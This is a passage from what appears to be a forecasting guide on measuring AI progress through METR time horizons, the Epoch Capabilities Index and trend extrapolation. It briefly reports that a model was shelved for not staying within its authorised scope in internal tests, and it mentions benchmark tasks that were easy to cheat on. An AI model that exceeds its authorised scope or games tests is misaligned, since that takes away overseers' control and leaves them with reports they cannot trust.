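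Logging every release in full would take too much time. ARC Prize's list has 38 entries between 9 June and 20 November 2026, about one every four days. Of these, 25 scored below 89% on ARC-AGI-2, while the best scored 95.8%. A forecaster interested in the frontier can give most releases a single line and write full records only for models near the best score on the relevant measure.

### Why release dates are an imperfect clock

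A plot of scores against release dates shows when the public got each capability, but the developer had the model earlier. According to the system card that Zvi reviewed, OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them. In it, OpenAI also calls Astra the first model it is "deploying externally" at its High level for AI self-improvement, so an internal model may have reached that level earlier.

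The length of this head start varies, which distorts a trend more than a constant head start would. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the release of GPT-6 Astra to add safety tests after finding that the model might reach the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. A limited set of organisations got access first, and paying customers were to follow within days. Only a small group of trusted testers could use the strongest cyber features.

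Some models are never released, so a record of releases misses them. OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September 2026 Reuters report, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. ARC Prize's list contains the smaller GPT-6.1 Sol but not GPT-6.1 Astra. In the public record, GPT-6.2 Astra follows GPT-6 Astra after 75 days, although OpenAI had another model in between.

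Uneven delays between finishing and releasing models can look like a change in the pace of progress. Suppose a developer finishes three models 120 days apart, each with twice the time horizon of the one before. It releases the first and third immediately but holds the second back for 45 days. The releases are then 165 and 75 days apart, so the doubling time seems to have fallen by more than half, even though it stayed at 120 days.

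Outsiders can rarely date an internal model exactly, but they can log announced delays, statements about internal use and when outside testers got access. How this evidence affects a forecast depends on whether the question covers public or internal models. News of a shelved release makes it less likely that a public model will pass a threshold by the deadline, but it is also evidence that the company already has a stronger model internally.

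### What the public record lacks

Even a careful log will have gaps, because developers and testers leave a lot unpublished. Costa set out to forecast AI milestones from public records, found that the data could not support the analysis he had planned, and audited the data instead. His audit runs to 12 August 2026 and covers 62 AI systems, 12 benchmark editions and 144 dated events, such as releases, test results and corrections. He had wanted to relate the computing power used to train a model to its later performance, but only seven of the 62 systems had both a training-compute estimate and a METR 50% time horizon.

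Of the 27 closed systems, whose developers keep the models on their own servers, 19 had no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026. The 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, all had a compute estimate, but none had a METR horizon. A trend line through the seven systems with both figures would therefore leave out every open-weight model and everything released in 2026, the year a forecaster most needs to know about.

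The results also come from few sources. Costa calculates that METR's share is so large that the sample is equivalent to having fewer than two equally productive testers, and only six of the 71 quantitative results came from peer-reviewed publications. The column for who ran the test is useful because ten results from one tester can share the same error, so they should not count as ten independent confirmations.

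Costa's audit is a single-author preprint. He chose the systems for his own analysis and does not present them as a census. He notes that companies may hold much fuller private records, but outsiders can't use those. When a developer withholds a figure, the log should have "not disclosed" and the date of the search in that cell. A blank could also mean that nobody looked, and an estimate borrowed from a similar model could later be mistaken for a measurement.

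## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

Most columns in a release log are short because models saturate a test or someone finds it faulty, and its replacement uses a different scale. METR's time horizon avoids this problem by measuring every task in the same unit, the time a skilled person needs to do it. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* describes how METR built the first version in March 2025. No single benchmark had tasks both easy enough for GPT-2 (2019) and hard enough for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (2025), so METR combined three sets of tasks. One has 66 single steps of software work that take a person 1 to 30 seconds. Another, RE-Bench, has research problems on which most experts can make some progress in eight hours. The third, HCAST, covers most of the lengths in between.

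### From test runs to a curve

The calculation starts with a list of tasks, the human time for each, and the results of the model's runs. A model might pass all six runs of a ten-minute task, four of six runs of a one-hour task and one of six runs of an eight-hour task. METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped line that falls from 100% towards 0%, to the results from all the tasks. The curve uses the logarithm of human time to base 2, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight:

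P = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here P is the model's chance of completing a task, t is the task's human time, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is the steepness of the curve. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and P is one half. Each doubling of t shrinks the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by the same factor. If β is 0.7, the odds halve with each doubling.

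A program then searches for the values of h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable. METR gives related tasks less weight in this search so that a model that happens to be good at one puzzle with many variants doesn't get too high a horizon. It sorts tasks into families and divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so nine variants of a puzzle count as three tasks.

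METR calculates each model's horizon without using its release date. It then plots the horizons against release dates and draws a trend line through the models that were the best of their time. The exponential growth on its chart is therefore an empirical finding rather than a result of how the horizon is calculated.

### Working through Claude Opus 4.5

On METR's original suite, Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, which are enough to reconstruct its curve. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 1.386. The two horizons differ by a factor of 10.7, or 3.42 doublings. Dividing 1.386 by 3.42 gives a β of about 0.41, so the odds of success fall by about a third each time task length doubles.

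| Human time for the task | Distance from the 50% horizon | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 11.3 doublings shorter | 99% |
| 27 minutes | 3.4 doublings shorter | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2.3 doublings shorter | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | none | 50% |
| 16 hours | 1.7 doublings longer | 33% |
| 40 hours | 3.1 doublings longer | 22% |

A model can complete some tasks longer than its horizon and fail some shorter ones. By this curve, Opus 4.5 would complete one in three tasks that take a person two working days and fail almost three in ten that take an hour.

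The seven seconds in the top row should not be taken literally, because the figure comes from the shape of the curve and METR has far too few tasks to check it. Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't measure reliability, and wants to see results at 95% or 99%. METR replies that measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and that a few broken tasks could ruin the measurement. If 2% of the tasks were impossible, for example, no model could reach 99% at any length. The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at a similar pace, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same, which is a reasonable but untested guess.

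Even the 80% figure is less reliable than it looks. The Decoder noted that Opus 4.5's 27 minutes was about the same as older models' and concluded that it was better mainly at long tasks. But *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* had found that 80% horizons were typically about a fifth of 50% horizons, which would give Opus 4.5 about 58 minutes. If its success rate fell that steeply as tasks got longer, its chance on a 16-hour task would be 26% instead of 33%.

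The unusually flat curve may be partly noise. METR's standard method estimates a separate β for each model. Fithian and his co-author Drew Nguyen, statisticians at Berkeley, compared this with a variant from METR's research notes in which all models share one β. The shared-β version was better at predicting held-out results on 11 of 12 measures. If a single β is right, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so it adds no further information. Forecasters should be slow to conclude from one model's 80% figure that reliability has stalled.

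### Where the human times come from

The people who attempt METR's tasks are professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to work as fast as they can. About four people attempt a typical task.

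METR had no usable human completion times for 29% of the 228 tasks in its January 2026 suite, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. Most tasks of eight hours or more have estimated times, compared with roughly a fifth of shorter tasks. The January suite more than doubled the number of long tasks, but the number of long tasks with measured times fell from six to five.

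An error in the estimated length of only the long tasks can distort the trend. Suppose the best model's measured horizon rises from one hour to eight in a year. That is three doublings, or one every four months. If the experts overestimated how long the long tasks take by a factor of two, the second horizon should have been four hours, so there were only two doublings, or one every six months. Underestimates would make progress look too slow.

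Cost is the main obstacle to replacing the estimates with measurements. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two timed attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and easily cost more than a million dollars. People also fail long tasks, and METR would have to pay for those attempts without getting a usable time.

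### Why the intervals widen near the top

METR calculates its 95% intervals by resampling. It draws task families, tasks and runs at random from the real data, with some drawn more than once and others left out, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. For Opus 4.5 on the original suite, the interval ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes. The upper end was 4.4 times the estimate, and the estimate was 2.6 times the lower end. METR attributed the upper end, more than 20 hours, to a shortage of data.

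The lopsidedness comes from the lack of hard tasks. A test can show that a model's horizon is no higher than a certain length only if it includes longer tasks that the model usually fails. Suppose a suite's longest tasks are ten 16-hour ones, only these count, and β is 0.41. A model that passes five has a horizon of 16 hours, and one that passes six has a horizon of 32. Passing eight gives 171 hours, nine gives 685, and ten gives no finite answer. One extra success doubles the horizon in the middle of the range but quadruples it near the top. In a real fit, the shorter tasks stabilize the estimate, but they provide little evidence about whether a strong model's horizon is 20 hours or 60.

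Lee attributes the very wide interval around Claude Opus 4.6 to the model solving some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which meant the results could not rule out a very long horizon. Increasing the number of long tasks from 14 to 31 narrowed the interval for Opus 4.5 to between 170 and 729 minutes, and its upper end fell to 2.3 times the estimate. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated.

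The intervals also leave out errors that resampling cannot reveal, such as a wrong estimate of how long a task takes a person or, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, a disputed rule on cheating.

### How the doubling time changed between editions

In the first edition, published in March 2025, METR estimated a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025. It also tried a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that steepens until it reaches infinity at a fixed date, and found that an exponential fitted much better. It did not use an S-shaped trend because it saw no sign of growth slowing, and because the early part of such a trend gives almost no information about where it will level off.

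For version 1.1, in January 2026, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53. It made many of these changes because tasks were confusing, easy to cheat on or wrongly scored. It also switched to different testing software and re-tested 14 of its 33 models. The table gives doubling times in days, with 95% intervals where METR published them.

| Models included | Original suite | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
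| Since 2019 | 195.8 (162 to 223) | 196.5 |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 (129 to 211) | 130.8 (107 to 161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 | 88.6 |

The first row barely changes, partly because METR did not re-test GPT-2, GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 and carried over their old results. In the second row, the doubling time falls by 21%, which amounts to 26% more doublings in a year. The two columns do not cover exactly the same models, but most of the difference comes from new estimates for old ones:

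| Model | Original suite | Version 1.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, November 2023 version | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-4 and Opus 4.5 came out about two years apart. On the original suite, their horizons differ by 5.1 doublings, or one every 4.7 months. Measuring the same, unchanged models on version 1.1 raises the difference to 6.5 doublings, or one every 3.7 months.

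METR attributes the changes mainly to the new selection of tasks and to chance differences between runs. The new software mattered less. When METR ran three models on the new suite with both the old and the new software, each model's horizon differed by only one to three minutes between the two. METR thinks the added tasks probably had a slightly different mix of difficulty from the original ones, since it had no strict rule for selecting them.

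The change may matter even though the new doubling time since 2023 lies within the old interval. METR points out that this interval describes how much the result would vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and most of the tasks were the same. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a re-analysis of METR's individual runs, counts 155 shared tasks and 1,707 shared runs, and warns that the two editions are not independent replications. The editions' agreement on exponential growth is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement between two separate studies would be.

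The doubling time depends more on the starting date than on the edition. Within version 1.1, the doubling time since 2019 is 2.2 times as long as the one since 2024, while switching editions changes no row by more than about a fifth. A quoted METR doubling time is therefore hard to interpret without the years it covers.

On 3 March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking an extreme shape when data are sparse. The correction has little effect on a trend that spans many doublings, because even the largest cut, 20%, is only about a third of a doubling. A 20% cut to the Opus 4.5 estimate would lengthen the doubling time since GPT-4 from 3.7 to 3.9 months.

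In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, the last model on the original chart. It then built a new edition, TH2, with tasks estimated to take people far longer than any in the earlier suites. On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues reportedly estimated the doubling time at 3.6 months, with an interval of 2.1 to 4.9 months, and the length of the longest tasks at 200 hours, or five working weeks.

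The new estimated doubling time is about 110 days, with an interval of roughly 64 to 149 days. That is compatible with both 89 days since 2024 and 131 days since 2023, but not with the first edition's seven months. It is the best evidence so far that the fast pace since 2024 did not come merely from the old suite's ceiling. It does not show that progress has sped up again, because 110 days is longer than the 89 days that version 1.1 gave for models since 2024, and the tasks differ. The interval is also wide for planning. Doubling every 110 days means a tenfold rise in task length in a year, while the ends of the interval mean about fivefold and fiftyfold rises.

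Measuring how long people take is an even bigger problem for tasks of this length. Two timed attempts at each of 50 tasks of 200 hours would take 20,000 hours, about ten years of full-time work for one person. The longest tasks will therefore probably rely on estimates for some time.

### Whether each doubling is equally hard

METR's formula assumes that each doubling of a task's human time makes it harder for a model by the same amount. In October 2026 Fithian and Nguyen tested this assumption with the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They used item response theory, a statistical method from educational testing that estimates the ability of students and the difficulty of exam questions together, with models in place of students and tasks in place of questions. A task that only strong models pass is rated as difficult, and the estimate also uses the task's human time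 and the results of similar tasks. They replaced METR's straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve.

The curve was close to straight over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. On average, a 20-minute task in METR's suite is only slightly harder for a model than a 3-minute one. A small gain in ability can therefore raise a model's horizon from 2 minutes to 30, which looks like almost four doublings on the chart. This is why a tenfold rise from 3 minutes was so much easier than one from 30.

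To test how well the curve predicted results it had not been fitted to, they divided the task families into five groups, fitted the model to four of them and predicted the results in the fifth. They repeated this for each group and scored the predictions in 12 ways. Their two new statistical models had better average scores than the shared-β version of METR's method in all 12. Much of the gain came from AI models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of those horizon estimates moved outside METR's published intervals.

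Frontier models now have horizons many hours long, so the flat stretch has little effect on the latest ones. It does affect the start of the trend, which begins with GPT-4 in 2023, but less than one might expect. When Fithian and Nguyen plotted each model's estimated ability instead of its horizon, and rescaled the result to fit METR's chart, the points almost matched METR's. The chart therefore seems to be a good record of how fast ability on these tasks has grown, though the conversion of ability into minutes is less accurate in places. Fithian and Nguyen do not dispute the exponential growth.

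In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed. The expected figure was about 60% if the runs were independent and METR's curve gave the right chance of success for each task. When a model always passes or always fails a task, six runs provide no more information than one. Adding runs is therefore a poor substitute for adding tasks, and thousands of runs don't give a forecaster thousands of separate pieces of evidence.

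The re-analysis assumes that METR's tasks represent real work and that the human times are accurate. It also covers only tasks of up to about 30 hours, and Fithian and Nguyen see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same straight line. TH2 now extends well past 30 hours. If difficulty is nearly flat somewhere between 30 and 200 hours, the best horizon could rise almost sevenfold after a small improvement in models. If difficulty rises steeply there, horizons could stall while models keep getting better. A fit that assumes a straight line would not reveal either problem.

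### What a time horizon does not mean

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often take it to mean two hours of unattended work by an agent. METR explains that agents are usually faster because they take fewer actions, look up fewer things and can often write in one attempt what a person would build up step by step.

The 50% success rate is also misunderstood. According to METR, a two-hour horizon falls somewhere between passing every two-hour task half the time and always passing half of them while always failing the rest. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always passed about a third, always failed about a third, and had mixed results on the remaining third. Retrying therefore helps less than the 50% figure might suggest. With this pattern, six attempts would produce at least one success on about two-thirds of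 tasks, compared with 98% if every run had an independent 50% chance.

The human times are for a capable person who is new to the project, such as a recent hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the code would finish many of the same tasks sooner, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may not be able to do what that employee does in two hours.

METR intends its time horizon to apply to tasks whose parts depend on one another, such as repairing a complex system where each fix reveals a new fault. The horizon does not measure the amount of work. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems do not make a 1,000-hour task, because a thousand people, or a thousand copies of a model, could each solve one.

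An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that AI can do an eight-hour job. Much of Witkin's criticism in *Against the METR graph* relies on METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Every task can be scored automatically, none involves other people or agents, few require careful use of a scarce resource, and few have severe consequences for a mistake. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers. This is a fair warning against using the chart to infer which jobs AI can do, but a weaker objection to using it to compare models, since they all face the same artificial conditions.

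Finally, a horizon is specific to the tasks used to measure it. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a well-known collection of mathematical problems that people solve by programming. It says the resulting horizons summarize only that benchmark and depend on the human baseline and the kind of task. It treats the logistic curve as a convenient fit, not an explanation of how a model's reasoning breaks down.

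In some fields, the time a task takes people may not predict at all whether a model will succeed at it. Fithian and Nguyen note that METR found only a weak link between the two for tasks that involve understanding videos, and that Mertens and colleagues (2026) found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work. The link is strong on METR's software tasks, but before using a time horizon in any other field, a forecaster should check that models fail more often on the tasks that take people longer.

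## Combining benchmarks and extending a trend

A capability index uses AI models' scores to put easy and hard tasks on one scale, whereas METR needs human working times to do this. If a model has been tested on both an old benchmark and a new one, its two scores show how much harder the new one is, which makes it possible to compare models that were tested on only one of them. An index can therefore draw on almost any published benchmark and can continue when one of them saturates.

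### Putting separate tests on one scale

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise around that point. It is steep if the tasks are similarly hard and shallow if the benchmark mixes easy and hard ones.

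Suppose three models have taken two tests, but only the middle model has taken both:

| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 50% | not run |
| Middle model | 88% | 27% |
| Newer model | not run | 73% |

The scale has no natural zero or unit, so we can set the easy test's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. The older model scored 50% on that test, so its capability is 0. The middle model scored 88%, or odds of a little over 7 to 1, whose natural logarithm is 2, so its capability is 2. If the hard test also has a slope of 1, the middle model's score of 27% puts it one unit below that test's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. The newer model scored 73% on the hard test, which puts it one unit above that difficulty, at 4. The older and newer models are therefore four units apart, although they never took the same test.

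The slope of the hard test was a guess, because four scores cannot determine five unknown numbers. With a slope of 2, the test's difficulty would be 2.5 and the newer model's capability would be 3, so the step from the middle model to the newer one would be half as large. Running the older model on the hard test would help determine the slope. The model should score about 5% if the slope is 1 and less than 1% if it is 2. On a test of 100 tasks, that is about five passes compared with one, and a gap that small could easily be due to chance. Ho and colleagues have this problem with the newest benchmarks. Most models score near zero on them, and they think their method probably overestimates how hard these benchmarks are.

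More data makes the links between tests much stronger. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, leaving out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer. They fixed the scale with WinoGrande, an old test of common-sense reasoning. They then fitted the capabilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between expected and actual scores, with a small penalty on extreme values. On benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the fitted values explained 71% of the variation on average. The estimated capabilities rise steadily over time, even though the calculation does not use release dates.

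### The Epoch index and its pace

Epoch AI applies this method to 41 benchmarks and sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. The table shows some of the models that set records, according to Epoch AI. All of them are reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

| Release | Model | Index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
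| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 133.0 to 138.0 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 147.1 | 145.3 to 148.5 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | none, fixed by definition |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 153.0 to 157.2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0 to 164.9 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Since September 2024, the record has risen by about 14 points a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* page put the rate since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The pace is better established than the ranking of the leading models. The intervals for GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5 overlap almost completely, so nobody can be confident which is more capable.

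GPT-6 Astra then scored 166 in September 2026. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November. These two scores are not in the table because they may come from different editions of the index. Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive, which can change a model's score even if nobody has retested it. Epoch has also moved to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026) says in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

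An index value is easier to understand when turned back into test scores. GPT-5 mini, at its medium setting, had a value of about 142 in an early edition of the index. Epoch AI lists the model's scores as 78% on a mock version of AIME, a school mathematics competition, and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder set of problems. A forecaster who expects the index to reach a certain value can use each benchmark's curve to find the expected score.

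### Choosing the series, the start and the curve

Extending a trend takes little calculation, but it requires several choices that can change the forecast. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) is a good example to follow because it tests many of the options for these choices.

The first step in extending a trend is to choose a data series. Epoch prepared its data in four ways. One series included only the models that set a record on release, and another included the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two used daily values, and one of these interpolated between records so that a burst of releases would not look like faster progress. Epoch's main conclusions were the same with all four.

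The start date matters more. Epoch AI estimated a pace of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards, and warned that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. A line from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 rises by 11 points a year. Choosing 15 instead of 11 adds four points to a twelve-month forecast, which is most of a doubling of the time horizon. A forecaster should therefore have a reason for the start date other than the slope it produces. One such reason is that the first reasoning models marked a change in how developers train models. Starting the trend there is still a choice made with hindsight, and another change could make the present trend obsolete too.

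Epoch compared eight candidate curves, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions on three of Epoch's four measures. Several curves with steadily accelerating growth did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a precise growth rate. These curves may be close together over past data but differ a great deal a year ahead. A forecaster can use the simplest adequate curve for the central estimate and the others to widen the range.

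### Holding out recent data

To test how well a curve forecasts, a forecaster can hide the latest results, fit the curve to the earlier ones and compare its predictions with what happened. This hold-out test is more informative than the curve's fit to the data that produced it, which is a poor guide to forecast accuracy. Epoch repeated the test many times, adding one observation to the fitted data each time. It measured the errors at the next release and over the following 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose six months as its main test before looking at the results.

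A small version is possible with the 13 record-setting reasoning models in Epoch's table, using a straight line and two cut-off dates:

| Records used | Fitted pace | Errors over the next six months (actual minus predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to June 2025 | 14.4 points a year | −0.5, −2.6, −1.5, −0.4 |
| Up to December 2025 | 13.1 points a year | 0.0, +1.3, +2.7, +1.8 |

The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.7 points. If errors follow a normal distribution, a 90% range is about ±2.8 points, which is 1.645 times the typical error.

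A line through all 13 models rises by 14.2 points a year and gives 165.3 for early September 2026, close to GPT-6 Astra's 166. For 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, it gives 167.9, with a range of roughly 165 to 171. Fable 5.2 scored 174, about six points above the line and about three above the top of the range. A change of edition could explain part of the gap. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, has 161 points in Epoch's table and 162 in a later Epoch analysis.

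The range was too narrow even without this complication. The eight errors amount to little more than two independent tests, because errors from the same cut-off share a fitted line and so tend to be in the same direction. The test is also easier than real forecasting, because Epoch used later data to calculate even the oldest scores. A stricter version would use the values Epoch had published by each cut-off date, which is another reason to keep a release log.

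One high score affects the next forecast, even though it does not show that the pace has changed. Extending the old line to 30 June 2027 gives 177. Starting from the new record and adding 14 points a year gives 183. A line fitted to all 15 scores, including the two from later editions, rises by 15.4 points a year and gives about 180. The first method treats the November jump as temporary, while the second treats it as permanent. The forecast range should include both 177 and 183, because choosing the middle figure doesn't remove this uncertainty.

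### What happened when reasoning models arrived

Ho and colleagues ran a more demanding hold-out test. They cut off their data in about October 2024 (the start of September, according to their chart's caption), extended the earlier trend in a straight line and compared it with actual capabilities over the following year. They deliberately chose an unfavourable date, since OpenAI had just introduced its first reasoning models. Capabilities exceeded the projection, and every model that set a new record after the cut-off was a reasoning model.

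The size of the shortfall depends on the growth rate the forecaster extends, though Ho and colleagues describe it as slight. On their original scale, before Epoch rescaled it, they put the growth rate before the spring of 2024 at 0.352 units a year. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 in June 2024. At that rate, the best model of August 2025 would have reached about 2.21, but GPT-5 reached 2.65. That shortfall of 0.44 units is more than a year of progress at the old rate. Using the average over the whole period, 0.55 units a year, would have made the shortfall about half as large. But a forecaster in 2024 could not have known that average, because it includes the reasoning models.

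Anyone forecasting in the summer of 2024 would have had past errors only from a period before reasoning models. This would have made a range based on those errors too narrow, just as it made the central estimate too low. Forecasters can allow for this by testing forecasts from cut-off dates just before known changes in method, as Ho and colleagues did, and giving those errors some weight in the final range.

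### A forecast from early 2025

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made forecasts for three agent benchmarks in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*. The target dates for their central forecasts on SWE-bench Verified have since passed.

Pimpale and colleagues forecast benchmark scores in two steps, using Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick the better one. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, like those used in chess. The researchers first fitted a straight line to the ratings of the best models by release date, then used all their models to fit an S-shaped curve from rating to benchmark score. For a future date, the line gives a rating and the curve turns it into a score. Predicting ratings first is useful because few models are at the frontier at any time, but many have both a rating and a score.

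The researchers compared six methods in hold-out tests on 38 models and six older benchmarks. Predicting the score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points, and using Elo as an intermediate measure reduced it to 9.5. Replacing Elo with a summary of each model's results on other benchmarks reduced the error slightly further, to 8.2. They chose Elo because almost every public frontier model had a rating. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the tests gave little evidence about forecasts eleven months ahead.

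"Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities" predicted that SWE-bench Verified scores in January 2026 would be 54% for models in the paper's own simple harness and 87% for models in the best harness anyone had built. (Its list of contributions rounds these to 55% and 85%.) The choice of harness already made a large difference, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet scoring about 33% in the simple one and 62.2% in the best public one. The paper also predicted that scores with the best harness would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027.

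According to *The November Revolution*, Claude Opus 4.5 raised the record to 79.2% in late November 2025. OpenAI's figure for February 2026 was 80.9%. The high forecast was therefore six to eight points too high, which is within the typical error of the hold-out tests. The low forecast applies only to the researchers' own harness, which stopped each run after 50 messages or two million tokens, so we cannot use public records to check it.

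Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all their data came from before reasoning models. But their curve for SWE-bench Verified levelled off at 100%, and their forecast of 87% was above the limit of about 84% implied by OpenAI's later audit. Faster progress probably raised the actual score and broken tasks lowered it, so the fairly small error is weak evidence that the method works. For RE-Bench, the researchers had set a maximum based on its designers' estimate of the best achievable score. Forecasters should do the same for any percentage score, and look for an audit before assuming that 100% is possible.

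### Checking the index against time horizons

Two measures of the same progress should give similar forecasts when converted to the same unit. As a rule of thumb, five index points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. This rule dates from the launch of the index, and Epoch AI doesn't specify a success rate for it. At 14 points a year, a doubling takes 5 ÷ 14 of a year, or 4.3 months. At 16 points a year, it takes 3.8 months. METR's latest estimate of the doubling time for the 50% horizon is 3.6 months, so the two measures agree well.

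The rule is approximate. Ho and colleagues fitted the relation between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models METR had tested, and checked it on the rest. Capability explained 85% of the variation in horizons, compared with a median of 62% for the individual benchmarks that had enough data. Their formula implies about 4.5 index points per doubling, which would shorten the doubling times to between 3.4 and 3.9 months. Because they derived the conversion from METR's own data, it was almost certain to agree with METR's older results. The relation has also roughly held for newer models and METR's new tasks, which is a more useful finding.

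Converting index scores to time horizons works less well for a single model. Aigazine reports that Epoch used the index to predict METR horizons of 4.9 hours for Gemini 3 Pro, 3.5 for GPT-5.2 and 2.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. METR measured around five hours for Opus 4.5, about twice what the index implied. A general index is likely to underestimate the time horizons of models that are especially good at software, and Ho and colleagues had already found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on SWE-bench Verified than its overall capability predicted.

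Forecasters can avoid some of this error when predicting coding ability by using Epoch's separate index for software engineering. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Jaeho Lee gives Astra 166 points overall and Claude Fable 5.1 164. Fable leads 167 to 164 on software engineering alone. Astra's overall lead comes largely from mathematics, where it scored 170.

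### Why the numbers may flatter the models

Some of the scores in the index come from developers, who can choose which ones to publish. Suppose a model's results on different tests scatter around its true index value with a standard deviation of five points, and its developer publishes the best four of eight. The average of those four would overstate the model's index value by about 3.6 points, or three months of progress. Epoch reduces this bias by running its own tests and adding results from independent leaderboards, which publish good and bad scores alike. The bias also matters less for a trend than for a ranking. If every developer always inflated its scores by 3.6 points, the measured pace of progress would not change. It would be too fast only if developers became more selective over time.

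A more basic objection is that equal steps on the index may not represent equal gains in capability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not represent the same gain in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. Epoch intends equal steps on its index to mean equal gains, but this depends on the statistical model. In the earlier example, changing one assumed slope halved the distance between two AI models. Converting a forecast back into scores on particular tests reduces the problem, because those scores can be checked without deciding whether steps on the index are equal.

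The same essay raises a problem with comparing measures. Developers train models on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain, so the faster growth since 2024 in both the index and the time horizon could partly reflect a shared measurement error. Epoch's results give this some support. The three measures on which it found faster growth all lean towards programming and mathematics, the fields best suited to such training. It found no acceleration on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks in which a model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. But WeirdML is only one exception, and Epoch had about a year of its results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a change.

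Sarma and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect signals instead of relying on one definitive measure. That works best when the signals have different faults, but the index and the time horizon share some of them. The shared faults hardly matter for forecasts of next year's benchmark scores, because developers will probably keep training for the same kinds of task, but they matter much more for forecasts about ordinary work. A second benchmark built from easily checked tasks would not reveal the gap Naam found between extrapolated horizons and OpenAI's internal ones, a gap he argues is widening.

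## Telling a sudden jump from noise

Claude Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the Epoch index's trend line, and a forecaster has to estimate how much of that gap will last. Some of it may be measurement error. Any real gain could have any of four causes, which are hard to tell apart in the week of a release but lead to different forecasts for the following year.

### Four causes of an apparent jump

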